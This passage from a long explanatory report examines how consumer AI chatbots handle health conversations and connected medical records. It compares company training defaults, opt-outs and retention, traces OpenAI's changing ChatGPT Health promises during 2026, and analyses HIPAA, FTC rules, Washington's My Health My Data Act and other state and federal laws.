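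Companies revise these documents often. Anthropic's log *Updates to our Privacy Policy* and the ConductAtlas record together show at least seven revisions between December 2024 and September 2026. Most were small, such as new details for users in South Korea, but the one in September 2025 changed how the company handled people's chats unless they objected.

### Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

King et al. and Mireshghallah and Li recorded the terms of the other large consumer services in 2025. The table shows those terms, which any of the companies may have changed since. xAI is Elon Musk's AI company, and its chatbot Grok is built into the social network X.

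| Service | Did the company train on consumer chats by default? | Could users opt out? | Other terms in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Gemini | Yes, for adults | Yes, through the Gemini Apps Activity setting, though Mireshghallah and Li found the process complicated | Google kept chats for 18 months by default. It kept chats that reviewers had read for up to three years, even if the user deleted them. |
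| Meta AI | Yes | King and colleagues found no clear way | Meta set no fixed limit on how long it kept chats. It also trained on posts, photos and captions, but not on private messages. |
| Microsoft Copilot | Yes, except for signed-in users under 18 | Yes | Microsoft did not train on the contents of uploaded files, and did not keep chats indefinitely as a rule. |
| xAI's Grok | Yes, for all X users | Yes, in X's settings for data sharing and personalisation | xAI staff could see "private" chats for moderation. X's terms allowed it to share data with outside "collaborators" for training. |

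In their position paper, Mireshghallah and Li give their opinion that companies' consent screens are "deceptive". The settings and periods they list come from the companies' own documents.

Google, Meta, Microsoft and X all run other large services, so they can combine what a person tells their chatbot with what they already know from that person's searches, posts or purchases. Microsoft told users in 2025 that it trained AI on data from its Bing search engine, its MSN news site, Copilot and people's interactions with ads. Meta announced in October 2025 that from 16 December it would use conversations with Meta AI to choose the ads and posts that people see. It exempted health from ad targeting, along with topics such as religion and politics.

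### What an opt-out does not stop

Turning off training does not stop every use of a person's chats, and feedback is the easiest exception to trigger. Suppose someone asks about back pain, admits to taking too many painkillers, and then taps the thumbs-up button under a helpful reply. Anthropic stores the entire conversation for up to five years and may train on it, according to its page *Is my data used for model training?*. It first removes the account ID and does not combine the feedback with the user's other chats, but the text may still describe the user well enough for someone to recognise them. Mireshghallah and Li quote an OpenAI page with the same rule on feedback from people who have opted out.

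Safety review is the other main exception. If Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat as a possible breach of its rules, the company may use it to train the models that detect harmful content, whatever the user's setting. It may keep the chat for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven. It can also link a flagged chat to the user to enforce its rules.

There is a good argument for this exception, since a person planning a crime could otherwise opt out and keep their chats away from the people improving the detection system. But Mireshghallah and Li object that the criteria for flagging are opaque. A patient who asks how many painkillers would be fatal, in order to stay well below that number, could plausibly trigger the system too.

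After a user opts out of training, OpenAI will not train on their new conversations. Anthropic goes further and also stops using older stored chats in future training runs, as its *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* explains. It does not remove those chats from a run that has already started or from a finished model, and no major developer offers users a way to do that.

The settings also apply only to training. Both companies may still analyse aggregated or de-identified chats for research and to improve their products, and Anthropic's July 2026 policy expressly added research on the effects of AI on society. HIPAA's standard for de-identified data does not apply to these companies. Removing an email address would not meet that standard if the chat still included "I hurt my back in Toledo on 3 May", because HIPAA counts exact dates and most places smaller than a state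 as identifiers.

Whether this harms users depends partly on what training does with their messages. Anthropic argues in *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* that models learn general patterns and do not store text like a database. That is a fair description of most training, but King and colleagues cite research showing that language models sometimes memorise personal details and repeat them.

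Mireshghallah and Li think that researchers have paid too much attention to memorisation and too little to stored conversations, which can leak or end up in a lawsuit. One of their examples is the more than 370,000 Grok conversations exposed through public links. They are probably right that stored conversations are the larger risk for most people. If so, Anthropic's training switch matters partly because it also determines how long the company keeps a copy of the conversations.

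### Consumer and business accounts

Companies that buy these services get the opposite default. OpenAI does not train on data from its API (the connection that software developers use to build on its models) or from its ChatGPT plans for organisations unless the customer opts in. Anthropic applies the same rule to its commercial products, according to the business version of its page *Is my data used for model training?*. The feedback exception still applies, but the owner of an organisation's account can disable the rating buttons for all its staff.

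Retention periods also differ. Anthropic automatically deletes API customers' data within 30 days, with exceptions such as when it needs the data to enforce its rules. Some customers negotiate an agreement under which it keeps nothing (Anthropic, *How long do you store my organization's data?*).

Privacy by default depends on the type of contract, not on whether the customer pays. People who pay for ChatGPT Plus or Claude Max are still consumers, and the companies train on their chats unless they opt out. King and colleagues describe a "two-tiered system" in which paying customers have privacy by default and the public does not, but that description doesn't fit these subscribers. They recommend that policymakers require an opt-in for everyone.

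The companies could reply that ordinary people's questions are valuable for training because they are varied, and that few people would volunteer them. Microsoft has made part of this argument, telling users that more diverse conversations help Copilot serve different languages and regions. But chatbots offered under the business terms can work well without training on customers' conversations by default, so doing this with consumers' conversations is a commercial choice, not a technical necessity.

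A business account keeps conversations out of the AI company's training but doesn't keep them private from the employer. Under OpenAI's policy, the administrators of a company's ChatGPT account can read what staff type into it. An employee who asks about back pain and is most concerned about their employer finding out may therefore have more privacy on a personal account, even with training switched on.

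The distinction also matters to clinics. A hospital can sign a business associate agreement for a commercial version of one of these products. HIPAA does not permit a doctor to paste an identifiable patient note into a personal account, because no such agreement covers it.

### Where a chatbot user has more control than a patient

A ChatGPT user can delete one conversation, all of them, or the whole account, and OpenAI will normally remove the data from its systems within 30 days. The user can also delete individual memories, export the full chat history, or use a temporary chat that never appears in that history. A patient cannot have an accurate entry erased from a chart, or ask a doctor to keep no notes of a visit. Other people may need the chart later, but usually only the user needs the chat.

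Deleting a chat does not always erase it. OpenAI does not promise to remove content that it has already de-identified and separated from the account for training. It may also keep data from banned accounts, or data that a court requires it to preserve. For several months in 2025, a federal court order in The New York Times' copyright lawsuit made OpenAI keep consumer chats that users had deleted, although those users were not parties to the case.

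In states where no privacy law grants a right to deletion, users have a delete button only as long as the company chooses to offer one. HIPAA gives patients fewer options, but a clinic cannot take them away.

A clinic has a legal deadline for answering a patient's request to amend a chart. If ChatGPT gives the wrong date for someone's car accident, OpenAI promises to consider a correction request "based on applicable law and the technical capabilities of our models", but it sets no deadline.

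## What changes when a patient puts a medical record into a chatbot?

Patients can type a test result into a chatbot or upload a photo of it. Since January 2026, ChatGPT has also been able to fetch results from the computer systems of many US hospitals and clinics, if the patient connects them. The transfer is legal because patients have a right to copies of their records, but HIPAA, the US health privacy law, does not cover ChatGPT's copy.

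Suppose the patient with the sore back has taken ibuprofen every day since the car accident. The doctor orders a blood test for creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys work less well. The result is 1.4 milligrams per decilitre, a little above the usual range.

### From the clinic to the patient's app

The laboratory sends the result to the clinic's electronic record system. HIPAA binds the laboratory and the clinic as covered entities, and any company that hosts the system for the clinic as a business associate.

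HIPAA's right of access entitles patients to a copy of their records, but a clinic can take weeks to answer an ordinary request. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 made copies much faster to get. The act and HHS's rules require makers of federally certified record systems to offer a standard connection that lets an app of the patient's choice read test results, medicines and diagnoses. Most hospitals use certified systems, partly because Medicare pays them less if they don't.

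The act also prohibits "information blocking", which means unreasonably interfering with access to electronic health information. HHS can fine software developers up to $1 million per violation and reduce Medicare payments to hospitals. Clinics therefore usually release a result as soon as the laboratory reports it, sometimes before the doctor has read it.

To connect the clinic, the patient searches for it in ChatGPT, signs in to the clinic's patient portal and approves the transfer. The clinic's system then issues a digital key that lets the app fetch new results until the key expires or the patient withdraws it.

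According to the HHS guidance *The access right, health apps, & APIs*, a clinic generally may not withhold records from an app the patient has chosen because of concerns about what the app will do with them. HIPAA does not protect the app's copy unless the developer is itself a covered entity or is working for one. The clinic's own copy remains protected, and the clinic is not liable under HIPAA if the app later leaks the data.

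Epic, a leading supplier of hospital record systems, opposed the connection rules in early 2020 because apps might misuse patients' data. HHS kept the rules but allowed clinics and their suppliers to warn patients about an app's privacy practices, as long as the warnings are accurate and unbiased. This arrangement makes sense because a hospital or software company that could block apps on privacy grounds could also use privacy as an excuse to stop patients from taking their records to a competitor. The drawback is that a patient can lose HIPAA's protection for the copy an app receives by approving a sign-in screen.

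### Who holds the copies

OpenAI launched the feature with b.well, a company that connects apps to health records. In January, b.well (2026) said that it provided the feature's "connectivity infrastructure" and that users explicitly authorise access to their records. b.well also works for health care organisations, and in that role it would normally be a business associate. When it fetches the creatinine result for ChatGPT, however, it acts for the patient and OpenAI, so under HHS's guidance HIPAA should not apply.

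By November 2026, OpenAI's help page on the feature no longer mentioned b.well. But any intermediary adds another holder of the record, as the table shows. State consumer health laws and general consumer law may apply to the copies that HIPAA does not protect.

| Copy of the creatinine result | Who holds it | Does HIPAA apply? | What the holder may do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The entry in the chart | The clinic, the laboratory and their contractors | Yes | Use it for treatment, payment and operations, and for the other purposes HIPAA permits |
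| The copy on its way to ChatGPT | An intermediary such as b.well | No | Deliver it to ChatGPT, within its contract with OpenAI and its own terms |
| The synced copy in ChatGPT | OpenAI | No | Answer the patient's questions, send unprompted updates, prevent fraud and meet legal duties, but not train foundation models or target ads |
| A ChatGPT reply that quotes the result | OpenAI | No | Keep it in the chat history, and use it to improve models if the patient's settings allow |
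| A "memory" from that conversation | OpenAI | No | Personalise later chats, and train models if the patient's settings allow |

A foundation model is the large general-purpose model a company builds its products on. The terms for the last three copies come from OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), dated 19 November.

OpenAI says in the notice that it does not sell users' personal data. It may share the data with vendors working on its instructions, or when it believes in good faith that a legal obligation requires it. It may also disclose data if it decides, "in our sole discretion", that someone has broken its terms or the law, or "in connection with a business transaction". A clinic can also pass on its charts when it sells the business, but HIPAA requires the buyer to be or become a covered entity, and OpenAI's notice has no such requirement.

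Patients get more control over ChatGPT's copy than over the chart. OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT* says that OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days if the patient disconnects the clinic. Anything ChatGPT has already quoted stays in the chat history until the patient deletes those conversations, and the patient also has to delete any memories. In June, an earlier OpenAI help page, *What is ChatGPT Health?*, said that disconnecting also deleted the records held by b.well.

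Correcting an error is also quicker. If the chart still lists a medicine that the patient has stopped taking, the patient can tell ChatGPT to update its list without waiting for a clinic to consider an amendment. But ChatGPT cannot change the clinic's record, so the next doctor will probably see the outdated list.

### How OpenAI's promise on training changed

OpenAI changed both the data it excludes from training and the moment at which ChatGPT asks for permission.

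| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI excluded from training its foundation models | When ChatGPT could use connected records |
|---|---|---|
| 7 January (launch to a small group) | All conversations in a separate Health space | Only in the Health space |
| 23 July (launch to US adults) | Connected records and any conversation that used them, whatever the user's training setting | In any chat, after asking each time by default |
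| 14 September | The same as in July | In any chat without asking each time, by default for new connections |
| 19 November | Connected records only. For conversations that refer to them, the user's training setting applies. | The same as in September |

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) described a space with its own chats, files and memories, none of which ChatGPT could use in conversations elsewhere. If someone began a health conversation in an ordinary chat, ChatGPT would suggest moving it into the Health space. OpenAI kept conversations in that space out of training, even if the user had not connected a medical record and only typed something like "My back has hurt since the car accident". On its June help page, OpenAI repeated the promise not to train on these conversations without qualification in several places, but in its answer about HIPAA it said that it did not train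 on health data "by default".

In July, OpenAI dropped the separate space and let ChatGPT use connected records in any chat. It explained that people with access to the space had held more than 70% of their health-related conversations elsewhere in ChatGPT. ChatGPT could, for example, consider a recorded food allergy when recommending a restaurant. OpenAI still excluded conversations that used connected records from training, even if the user's training setting was on.

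But from July, other health conversations had weaker protection. If the patient typed the creatinine figure or uploaded a PDF of the result, the ordinary training setting applied. People looking after a relative are particularly likely to type or upload results, because OpenAI says the connected feature is for the user's own records. For anyone else's, it suggests a separate account or a project with uploaded files. Conversations that use Health can also create memories that ChatGPT draws on in other chats. Users who had tried the January version kept their old chats in a project with that version's controls, including separate memories.

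In September OpenAI changed the default for new connections so that ChatGPT can use the records whenever they are relevant, without asking each time. It now asks only before sensitive actions, such as emailing someone a training plan based on the user's data. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) gave the reason that more than 70% of Health users had already chosen to allow access without a prompt each time. This is fair evidence of what most users find convenient, but up to 30% had kept the prompts, and new users who want them must now find the setting.

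OpenAI's help page still carried the July promise on 3 November. On 19 November, OpenAI replaced the promise in its privacy notice. Under the new notice, it may use conversations that refer to connected data, "and content derived from it", to improve its models, depending on the user's settings. The one reason OpenAI gave was to "help make ChatGPT a more capable health assistant." On the same day, it announced that Health would expand to Android, its desktop app and "dots", its always-on AI agents. *ChatGPT Health Comes to Android* (Faisal, 2026) noted that the updated notice accompanied the expansion.

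### What the November change means for one test result

Suppose the patient asks ChatGPT whether ibuprofen could explain the creatinine result. ChatGPT replies that the level was 1.1 in March and 1.4 on 12 October, and that daily ibuprofen can affect the kidneys. OpenAI is still not allowed to train its foundation models on the synced record. But if the patient's training setting is on, as it is by default, OpenAI may use the whole conversation for training, including the results and date that ChatGPT repeated from the record.

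The remaining exclusion mostly protects the parts of the record that never come up in conversation. That is still worth having, because a chart can hold years of material, and an old psychiatric diagnosis stays out of training if neither the patient nor ChatGPT mentions it. But people often ask about the parts that worry them most.

OpenAI also narrowed its wording on advertising. In July and early November, it said it would not target ads using connected records or the conversations that used them. In the new notice, it makes that promise only for the synced data. It does not say it will use the conversations for ads, and leaving them out of the promise may be careless drafting.

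OpenAI also doesn't say whether the change affects conversations from before 19 November. When someone connected a clinic in August, OpenAI was promising to exclude those conversations from training regardless of the user's training setting. Training on them now would break that promise, whereas applying the new terms to later conversations changes the terms from then on. OpenAI says it "may" send an email or other notice of important changes, but it doesn't commit to doing so. By contrast, a clinic would need the patient to sign again before using a chart for a new purpose that requires authorization.

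A patient can still opt out of training by turning off the training setting or using a temporary chat. By default a temporary chat cannot use connected records, but since August users have been able to choose a personalised version that can. If the patient later saves the temporary chat, it becomes an ordinary one and the usual training setting applies. Locking a chat with a PIN, which OpenAI introduced in October, hides it from the chat history but does not affect whether it is used for training.

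In its one sentence on the subject, OpenAI understates the case for using these conversations. A real patient's question about a real result could expose mistakes that prepared tests miss, and correcting them would help other patients. That could justify asking people to contribute, but it does not explain why OpenAI made contribution the default four months after promising users that their training setting would make no difference.

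### Claude's health connections

Anthropic announced its own version in January 2026, in *Advancing Claude in healthcare and the life sciences*. US subscribers to the paid Pro and Max plans could connect medical records through HealthEx, a company that gathers patients' records, or laboratory results through Function, a blood-testing service. Anthropic also announced connections to Apple Health and its Android equivalent. Users had to opt in and could disconnect at any time, and Anthropic said it did not use their health data to train models.

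That promise leaves the same gap between a record and a conversation about it. Anthropic's help pages give a general rule for connected services, which excludes from training the raw content that Claude retrieves but not material copied into the conversation. It is unclear whether the creatinine result counts as copied material when Claude quotes it in a reply. If it does, Anthropic's position is close to the one OpenAI has held since November. Claude carries no ads, so the advertising question does not arise.

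### The same products in a hospital

OpenAI sells a separate version, ChatGPT for Healthcare, to hospitals and other health organisations, and offers ChatGPT for Clinicians to individual professionals. Both support HIPAA compliance, and hospitals can sign a business associate agreement. OpenAI says the consumer feature is not intended for clinical use and comes with no such agreement.

The hospital version is gaining access to charts too. In September 2026 OpenAI announced tools that let health organisations connect ChatGPT to authorised patient records (Broderick, 2026, *OpenAI announces new tools that connect ChatGPT with authorized patient records*). Two months later, it introduced agents that can carry out work across health care software (OpenAI, *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare*). Anthropic also announced its equivalent, Claude for Healthcare, in January.

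If the patient's doctor uses the hospital version to interpret the creatinine result, OpenAI is a business associate. It may use the result only as HIPAA and its agreement with the hospital allow, and by default it does not train on business customers' data. HHS can penalise OpenAI directly if it misuses the record. The doctor does not need to ask the patient first, because the result is being used for treatment.

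So OpenAI can hold the same number twice under different rules. The patient decides whether the consumer copy exists and can delete it, but its protection depends largely on terms that OpenAI can rewrite. HIPAA protects the hospital's copy regardless of those terms, but the patient has no say over that copy. The hospital's agreement could still allow OpenAI to de-identify records, after which HIPAA would no longer apply to them.

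### Is it worth connecting a record?

One practical argument for these tools is that patients get little time with doctors. Ashley Alexander, OpenAI's vice-president of health products, told reporters that the average US doctor's appointment lasts less than 15 minutes and that patients must often make sense of scattered information alone, according to Fierce Healthcare. In its July announcement, OpenAI quoted an early tester with several overlapping conditions who used ChatGPT to build a timeline and write summaries for a physical therapist. OpenAI chose that testimonial, but scattered records are a common problem. Someone who sees three specialists in three hospital systems may have no doctor who has read all of their records.

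Test results often arrive before the doctor calls. A patient who sees a result flagged as high on a Friday evening will probably look it up, and an answer that takes earlier results into account should be more useful than a general web page. The right of access exists partly so that patients can use their records this way. They don't need anyone's approval to show their records to a friend, a second doctor or a computer program.

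OpenAI also had physicians test the product extensively before release, and every GPT-5.6 model outperformed the older GPT-5.5 on HealthBench Professional, a set of difficult health tasks that OpenAI uses to evaluate its models. These results show progress on answering medical questions, but not whether patients who connect their records end up healthier or make better decisions.

Critics worry about misplaced trust as well as privacy. Austria (2026) writes in *If AI Reads Your Medical Record, It Should Show Its Work* that ChatGPT's suggestions "can sound complete even when the records behind them are not". This could happen in the creatinine example, because the patient bought the ibuprofen in a supermarket and it may not appear in the chart. Unless the patient mentioned the tablets, ChatGPT would have a raised result and a medication list with no obvious explanation for it. OpenAI tells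 users that connected information may be incomplete or out of date, and that they should check important details against the original source.

Austria also describes a lawsuit by Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida. Winters asked ChatGPT about his symptoms for weeks before he had a massive pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs) in July 2025. His complaint alleges that ChatGPT called a new tenderness "not something dangerous". He sued on 22 July 2026, the day before OpenAI made Health broadly available, and asked the court to pause OpenAI's health care products until independent auditors had examined them.

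The lawsuit is weak evidence about connected records, because Winters used an earlier version of ChatGPT without them. A record that showed a risk factor for clots might have prompted a warning, but an incomplete one might have made the chatbot's reassurance more convincing. His case is better evidence for the broader concern that people can delay care because a chatbot sounds confident, and ChatGPT can now offer health suggestions without being asked.

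Austria wants patients to decide which records an AI system sees, and wants the system to disclose what its answers are based on. OpenAI has partly met both aims. By June, ChatGPT could cite medical records in its answers, and users choose which clinics to connect and which categories of Apple Health data to share. But choosing a clinic gives patients much less control than choosing individual documents. A patient who only wants help with a kidney test may also share years of other entries, and OpenAI advised people on its June help page to connect their records only if they were comfortable with anything in them being in ChatGPT.

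## Which US laws protect health information outside HIPAA?

Under federal law, an AI company outside HIPAA is bound by little beyond its own privacy policy. Washington State and several other states restrict what companies may do with health information, even if their policies allow more. Washington's restrictions apply to AI companies outside HIPAA, and the other states' restrictions probably do too.

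### The Federal Trade Commission and broken promises

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in business. To prove deception, the FTC must show that a company said or left out something likely to mislead reasonable customers on a point that mattered to them. It does not have to prove intent to mislead.

A broken privacy promise easily fits this definition, so the FTC could bring a case if OpenAI trained its foundation models on synced medical records despite promising not to. In 2023 the agency fined GoodRx, a prescription-discount app, $1.5 million for sharing health information it had promised not to share, as Petrie-Flom Center's *A New Bill Would Extend Health Privacy Law to Your Phone* recounts.

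A company can avoid most deception cases by promising little. Enforcement usually depends on whether the company did what its policy said, according to Paubox's *Senate committee advances privacy bill for non-HIPAA health data* (2026). No general federal law requires a company to ask before training a model on people's chats.

The ban on unfair practices goes further because it can apply even when a company has broken no promise. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. In 2004 the FTC applied this test to Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading course. The company had rewritten its privacy policy and then rented out information that customers had supplied under the old one. In February 2024, FTC staff warned AI companies that quietly changing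 their terms to allow training on customers' data could be unfair or deceptive.

OpenAI's notice of 19 November 2026 raises the same issue. If the company trained on older conversations about connected records, despite its earlier promise, a case against it would look much like Gateway Learning's. A case about later conversations would be harder to win.

The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. Instead, it gets an order, often lasting 20 years, and can seek penalties if the company violates it. The order itself can be burdensome. In 2021, one required Everalbum, a photo-storage app, to delete face-recognition models it had built with users' photos. Users cannot sue under the FTC Act.

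State attorneys general can act under similar state laws. On 14 October 2026, eight of them filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI (Cobun Zweifel-Keegan, IAPP, *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media*). They allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while rushing safety testing. They also allege that the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, according to Levy (2026), *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*. The claims are unproven and mostly concern safety, but they rest on the same kind of law that covers broken privacy promises.

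Privacy promises are especially unreliable when the company that made them is put up for sale. Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, had told users that it would not sell their personal information. It then planned to auction its platform on 1 December 2026, along with the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, including chats with "therapist" and "physician" characters. Under the proposed terms, the buyer would not have had to follow Character.AI's privacy policies or honour requests to delete data, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). A bipartisan group of 42 attorneys general challenged the plan in court.

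### What the Health Breach Notification Rule requires

The FTC also enforces the Health Breach Notification Rule, which applies to companies outside HIPAA that offer "personal health records", meaning electronic records that can draw health information from more than one source and are mainly for the individual's own use. When the FTC amended the rule in 2024, it clarified that the rule covers health apps and that a breach includes a company's own unauthorised disclosure as well as theft by hackers.

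ChatGPT's Health feature seems to fall under the FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule, since it combines records from clinics with data from Apple Health. It is less clear whether the rule covers an ordinary chat about back pain. If OpenAI passed a synced blood test to an advertiser without the patient's permission, it would have to notify the patient without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days at most, and say who received the data. If the breach affected 500 or more people, OpenAI would have to notify the FTC at the same time, and also the news media if 500 or more of them lived in one state. Penalties can exceed $50,000 per violation.

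Two of the five commissioners voted against the 2024 amendments, arguing that the changes went beyond what Congress had authorised. One of them, Andrew Ferguson, later became the agency's chairman. The rule also has little effect on AI training, because it mainly covers data that others obtain without permission.

Other federal rules restrict where companies may send health data, regardless of what they have promised. The Atlantic Council's *The US AI health data collision* (2026) cites a Justice Department programme and a 2024 act that limit transfers of Americans' sensitive data to countries such as China. Neither restricts what an American company does with the data within the United States.

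### Washington's My Health My Data Act

The *Washington My Health My Data Act* (2023) applies to any company, large or small, that does business in the state or aims products at people there, if it decides why and how to process their health data.

Consumer health data means information that can be linked to a person and that identifies their past, present or future health. It includes symptoms, medicines and test results, as well as conclusions about a person's health that a company draws from other information. The Washington State Office of the Attorney General's *Protecting Washingtonians’ Personal Health Data and Privacy* gives the example of a shop that used customers' purchases to score how likely they were to be pregnant. A toilet paper purchase is not health data by itself.

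A chatbot company can therefore hold consumer health data without offering a health product. A lawyer writing in Terms.Law's *Washington MHMDA for AI health tools* says this often surprises AI start-ups. In the lawyer's view, a system is processing such data once a Washington user types that they have been anxious and the model responds.

The act may also protect people in other states, because it covers anyone whose health data a company collects in Washington, and "collect" includes processing the data in any manner. Several large cloud providers have data centres there. The privacy lawyer Mike Hintze argues in *The Washington My Health My Data Act* (Privacy + Security Academy, 2023) that the act could therefore reach a huge amount of data about people who live elsewhere. A court might read it more narrowly.

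In some ways the act is stricter with a chatbot company than HIPAA is with a clinic.

| What the organisation wants to do | What a clinic needs under HIPAA | What a chatbot company needs under Washington's act |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the patient or answer the question | Nothing | Nothing |
| Improve its own service | Nothing, if the work counts as health care operations | Consent, unless the use is necessary for the service the person requested |
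| Share the data with another company | Nothing for treatment, payment and some operations; otherwise usually an authorization | A separate consent, unless sharing is necessary for the service |
| Sell the data | A signed authorization | A signed authorization that names the buyer and expires after a year |
| Refuse to delete accurate data | Nothing, since patients have no general right to deletion | An exemption, such as data it needs to investigate fraud |

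Consent under the act must be a "clear affirmative act" that is specific, informed and voluntary. A company cannot get consent by having people accept general terms of use or by using a design that undermines their choice. The request must state the categories of health data and the specific ways the company will use them.

The authorization for sale resembles HIPAA's, but the company may not make its service conditional on a signature. Under the act, a sale is any exchange for money or "other valuable consideration". A transfer of data in a merger or bankruptcy is not a sale if the new owner complies with the act. On that reading, a buyer of Character.AI's chats would have to honor Washington users' deletion requests, whatever the terms of the auction.

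Users can also get a list of every outside company that received their data, while HIPAA does not require such a list for routine sharing. After a deletion request, the company has 45 days to act, with one possible extension, and up to six months to clear its backups. It must also pass the request on to the companies it shared the data with. The act does not mention models already trained on the data.

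A violation of Washington's My Health My Data Act automatically counts as an unfair or deceptive practice under the state's Consumer Protection Act, so both the attorney general and individuals can sue. Individuals must show that the violation injured their "business or property", and embarrassment or worry is not enough. The first private lawsuit came on 10 February 2025, nearly a year after the main rules took effect, according to Orrick's *First Lawsuit Filed Under Washington’s My Health My Data Act* (2025). The suit accused Amazon of collecting data through software built into other companies' apps, so it did not test how the act applies to a chatbot.

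### May a company train on a Washington resident's health chats by default?

Suppose someone in Seattle types "My back has hurt since the car accident" into a personal ChatGPT account and leaves the default training setting on. No court appears to have decided whether OpenAI may train on that message.

The message is consumer health data because it describes a symptom and OpenAI can link it to an account. Training on it counts as collection because the act defines collection to include any kind of processing. OpenAI therefore needs the person's consent unless training is necessary to provide the service the person requested.

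An opt-out default does not seem to be consent, because leaving a switch alone is not an affirmative act. Agreeing to the terms of service at sign-up does not count either. Anthropic has a better argument that its users consented, because it made them choose a setting before they could continue. But the switch was already on and the request covered chats in general, so a Washington court could find the consent too unspecific for health data.

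So the dispute would probably depend on what counts as necessary, which the act does not define. The argument against the company is that ChatGPT can answer the question about back pain without training on it, as it does for business customers and for people who have turned training off. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that rules of this kind, if read narrowly, could effectively ban training on consumer health data regardless of what companies promise.

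OpenAI would probably reply that people are asking for an assistant that keeps improving, and that it can only improve by learning from real conversations. IAPP's *Assessing necessity under state health privacy laws* gives this argument some support. It suggests that necessity could extend to uses an average customer would expect, and mentions product improvement as a possible example. But it also calls product improvement a grey area that would need strong reasons centred on the user, and suggests asking whether other data could serve the same purpose. OpenAI has plenty of chats that have nothing to do with health, although they would be less useful for teaching a model to answer medical questions.

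The company could also argue that it removes identifying details before training, since the act does not cover de-identified data. But it would have to process the identifiable message to remove those details. The act also treats data as de-identified only if it cannot reasonably be linked to a person and the company publicly commits not to re-identify it. OpenAI says only that it takes steps to reduce personal information in its training data.

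The user in Seattle has the stronger case under the act's wording, especially for conversations about connected records, because a company must get "affirmative consent" before using health data for a purpose that its health privacy policy did not previously disclose. OpenAI acknowledges in its notice that information given to the Health feature may be consumer health data under Washington and Nevada law. But the November version relies on the user's existing training setting for a use that the company had ruled out since July.

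An individual would still find it difficult to win in court, because it is hard to show that training on a message about back pain caused anyone to lose money or property. A paying subscriber might argue that they did not get the privacy they paid for. The attorney general does not have to show such a loss and is more likely to bring a test case. The act also exempts some uses. For example, companies may process health data to detect fraud or illegal activity if they can prove that the exemption applies.

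### Nevada, California and other states

Nevada's law, Senate Bill 370, took effect on 31 March 2024, the same day as Washington's main rules. It also requires consent for collection that is not necessary for a requested service, and written authorization for sale. Only the state can enforce it. Its definition of consumer health data is narrower than Washington's, covering only information that a company uses to identify someone's health status. OpenAI could argue that it trains on the back-pain message to improve its model, not to identify the person's health status. This argument is weaker in Washington, where the information only has to identify the person's health status.

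Connecticut has added consumer health data to its general privacy law, also without giving individuals a right to sue. WilmerHale's *First Lawsuit Filed Under Washington's My Health My Data Act* (2025), which compares the states, lists a similar New York health privacy bill as awaiting the governor's signature, but the governor later vetoed it. Virginia lets individuals sue, but its health-specific law covers only reproductive and sexual health information.

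The California Consumer Privacy Act, which applies to large companies, classes information about a person's health as sensitive and lets people tell a company to use it only for the services they would reasonably expect. Until they do, the company may generally use it as its notice describes, so an opt-out default for training is easier to defend in California than in Washington. The right to limit use does not apply to companies that do not use the information to infer things about the person.

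California's Confidentiality of Medical Information Act could also restrict AI companies. It treats a business as a health care provider if the business offers software designed to hold people's medical information so that they can manage it. Such a business needs a person's authorization to use the information for anything unnecessary to their care, and patients can claim $1,000 each if it negligently releases their records. A general chatbot may fall outside this definition, but a feature that syncs a patient's chart seems more likely to meet it. OpenAI could still argue that it does not provide care.

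About 20 states now have general privacy laws. Most require consent for sensitive data, but many define health data narrowly. Virginia's law protects a health *diagnosis*, so a message about an undiagnosed sore back may not count as sensitive. It also lets companies use data for internal research to improve their products, which gives them a plausible basis for training AI models. Training is harder to justify under Maryland's law, which allows companies to process sensitive data only where "strictly necessary" for a product the person requested and bans the sale of that data even with consent.

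### Mental-health and companion chatbots

Several states have passed laws about chatbots that people use for emotional support. Most concern safety, such as Illinois's ban on companies offering AI therapy without a licensed professional. Utah's 2025 law covers data, barring companies from selling or sharing what Utah users tell a mental-health chatbot, with limited exceptions, and from using those messages to choose advertisements. The law applies to chatbots that a company presents as therapy or that a reasonable person would take for therapy, so a general assistant such as ChatGPT may fall outside it even when someone uses it for therapy.

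On 24 March 2026, Washington's governor signed a law on "companion" chatbots, which simulate a continuing relationship with the user. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Enterprise DNA's *Washington HB 2225 AI companion chatbot law 2026* (2026). Individuals can sue under it on the same basis as under the health data act, but it sets no fixed sum in damages. Oregon's version does, according to the legal news service LexBlog. A fixed sum matters because people rarely lose money when a chatbot mistreats them.

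### The Health Information Privacy Reform Act

Two bills in Congress would set national rules. Senator Bill Cassidy, a Louisiana Republican and a doctor, introduced the Health Information Privacy Reform Act (HIPRA) in November 2025. The Senate health committee, which he chairs, approved a heavily rewritten version 22 to 0 on 30 July 2026. It would cover identifiable health information held by companies outside HIPAA, including apps, makers of wearable devices and AI developers.

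Alston & Bird's *HIPRA Advances Out of Senate HELP Committee* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the main changes:

- **Data minimisation:** Companies could not collect, process or keep health information beyond what is reasonably necessary. The exceptions include completing a transaction the person requested, preventing fraud, and research under an ethics board.
- **Sale:** A company would need written, revocable authorization to sell, license or transfer health information or use it for marketing.
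- **De-identification:** Of HIPAA's two methods, removing a fixed list of identifiers would no longer be enough without an expert's determination. The bill would also prohibit attempts to re-identify people.
- **AI:** HHS would have to write binding rules on how the "minimum necessary" standard applies to AI, and review them at least every three years.

The AI rules would cover information that companies use to "train, develop, validate, modify, or operate" a model, according to the bill's text in *The Senate Rewrote HIPRA* (Budhraja, 2026). Because the rules cover operating a model, they could also limit how much of a patient's chart a chatbot may read when it answers a question. They would apply to protected health information under HIPAA too, so they would affect hospitals that train AI on charts.

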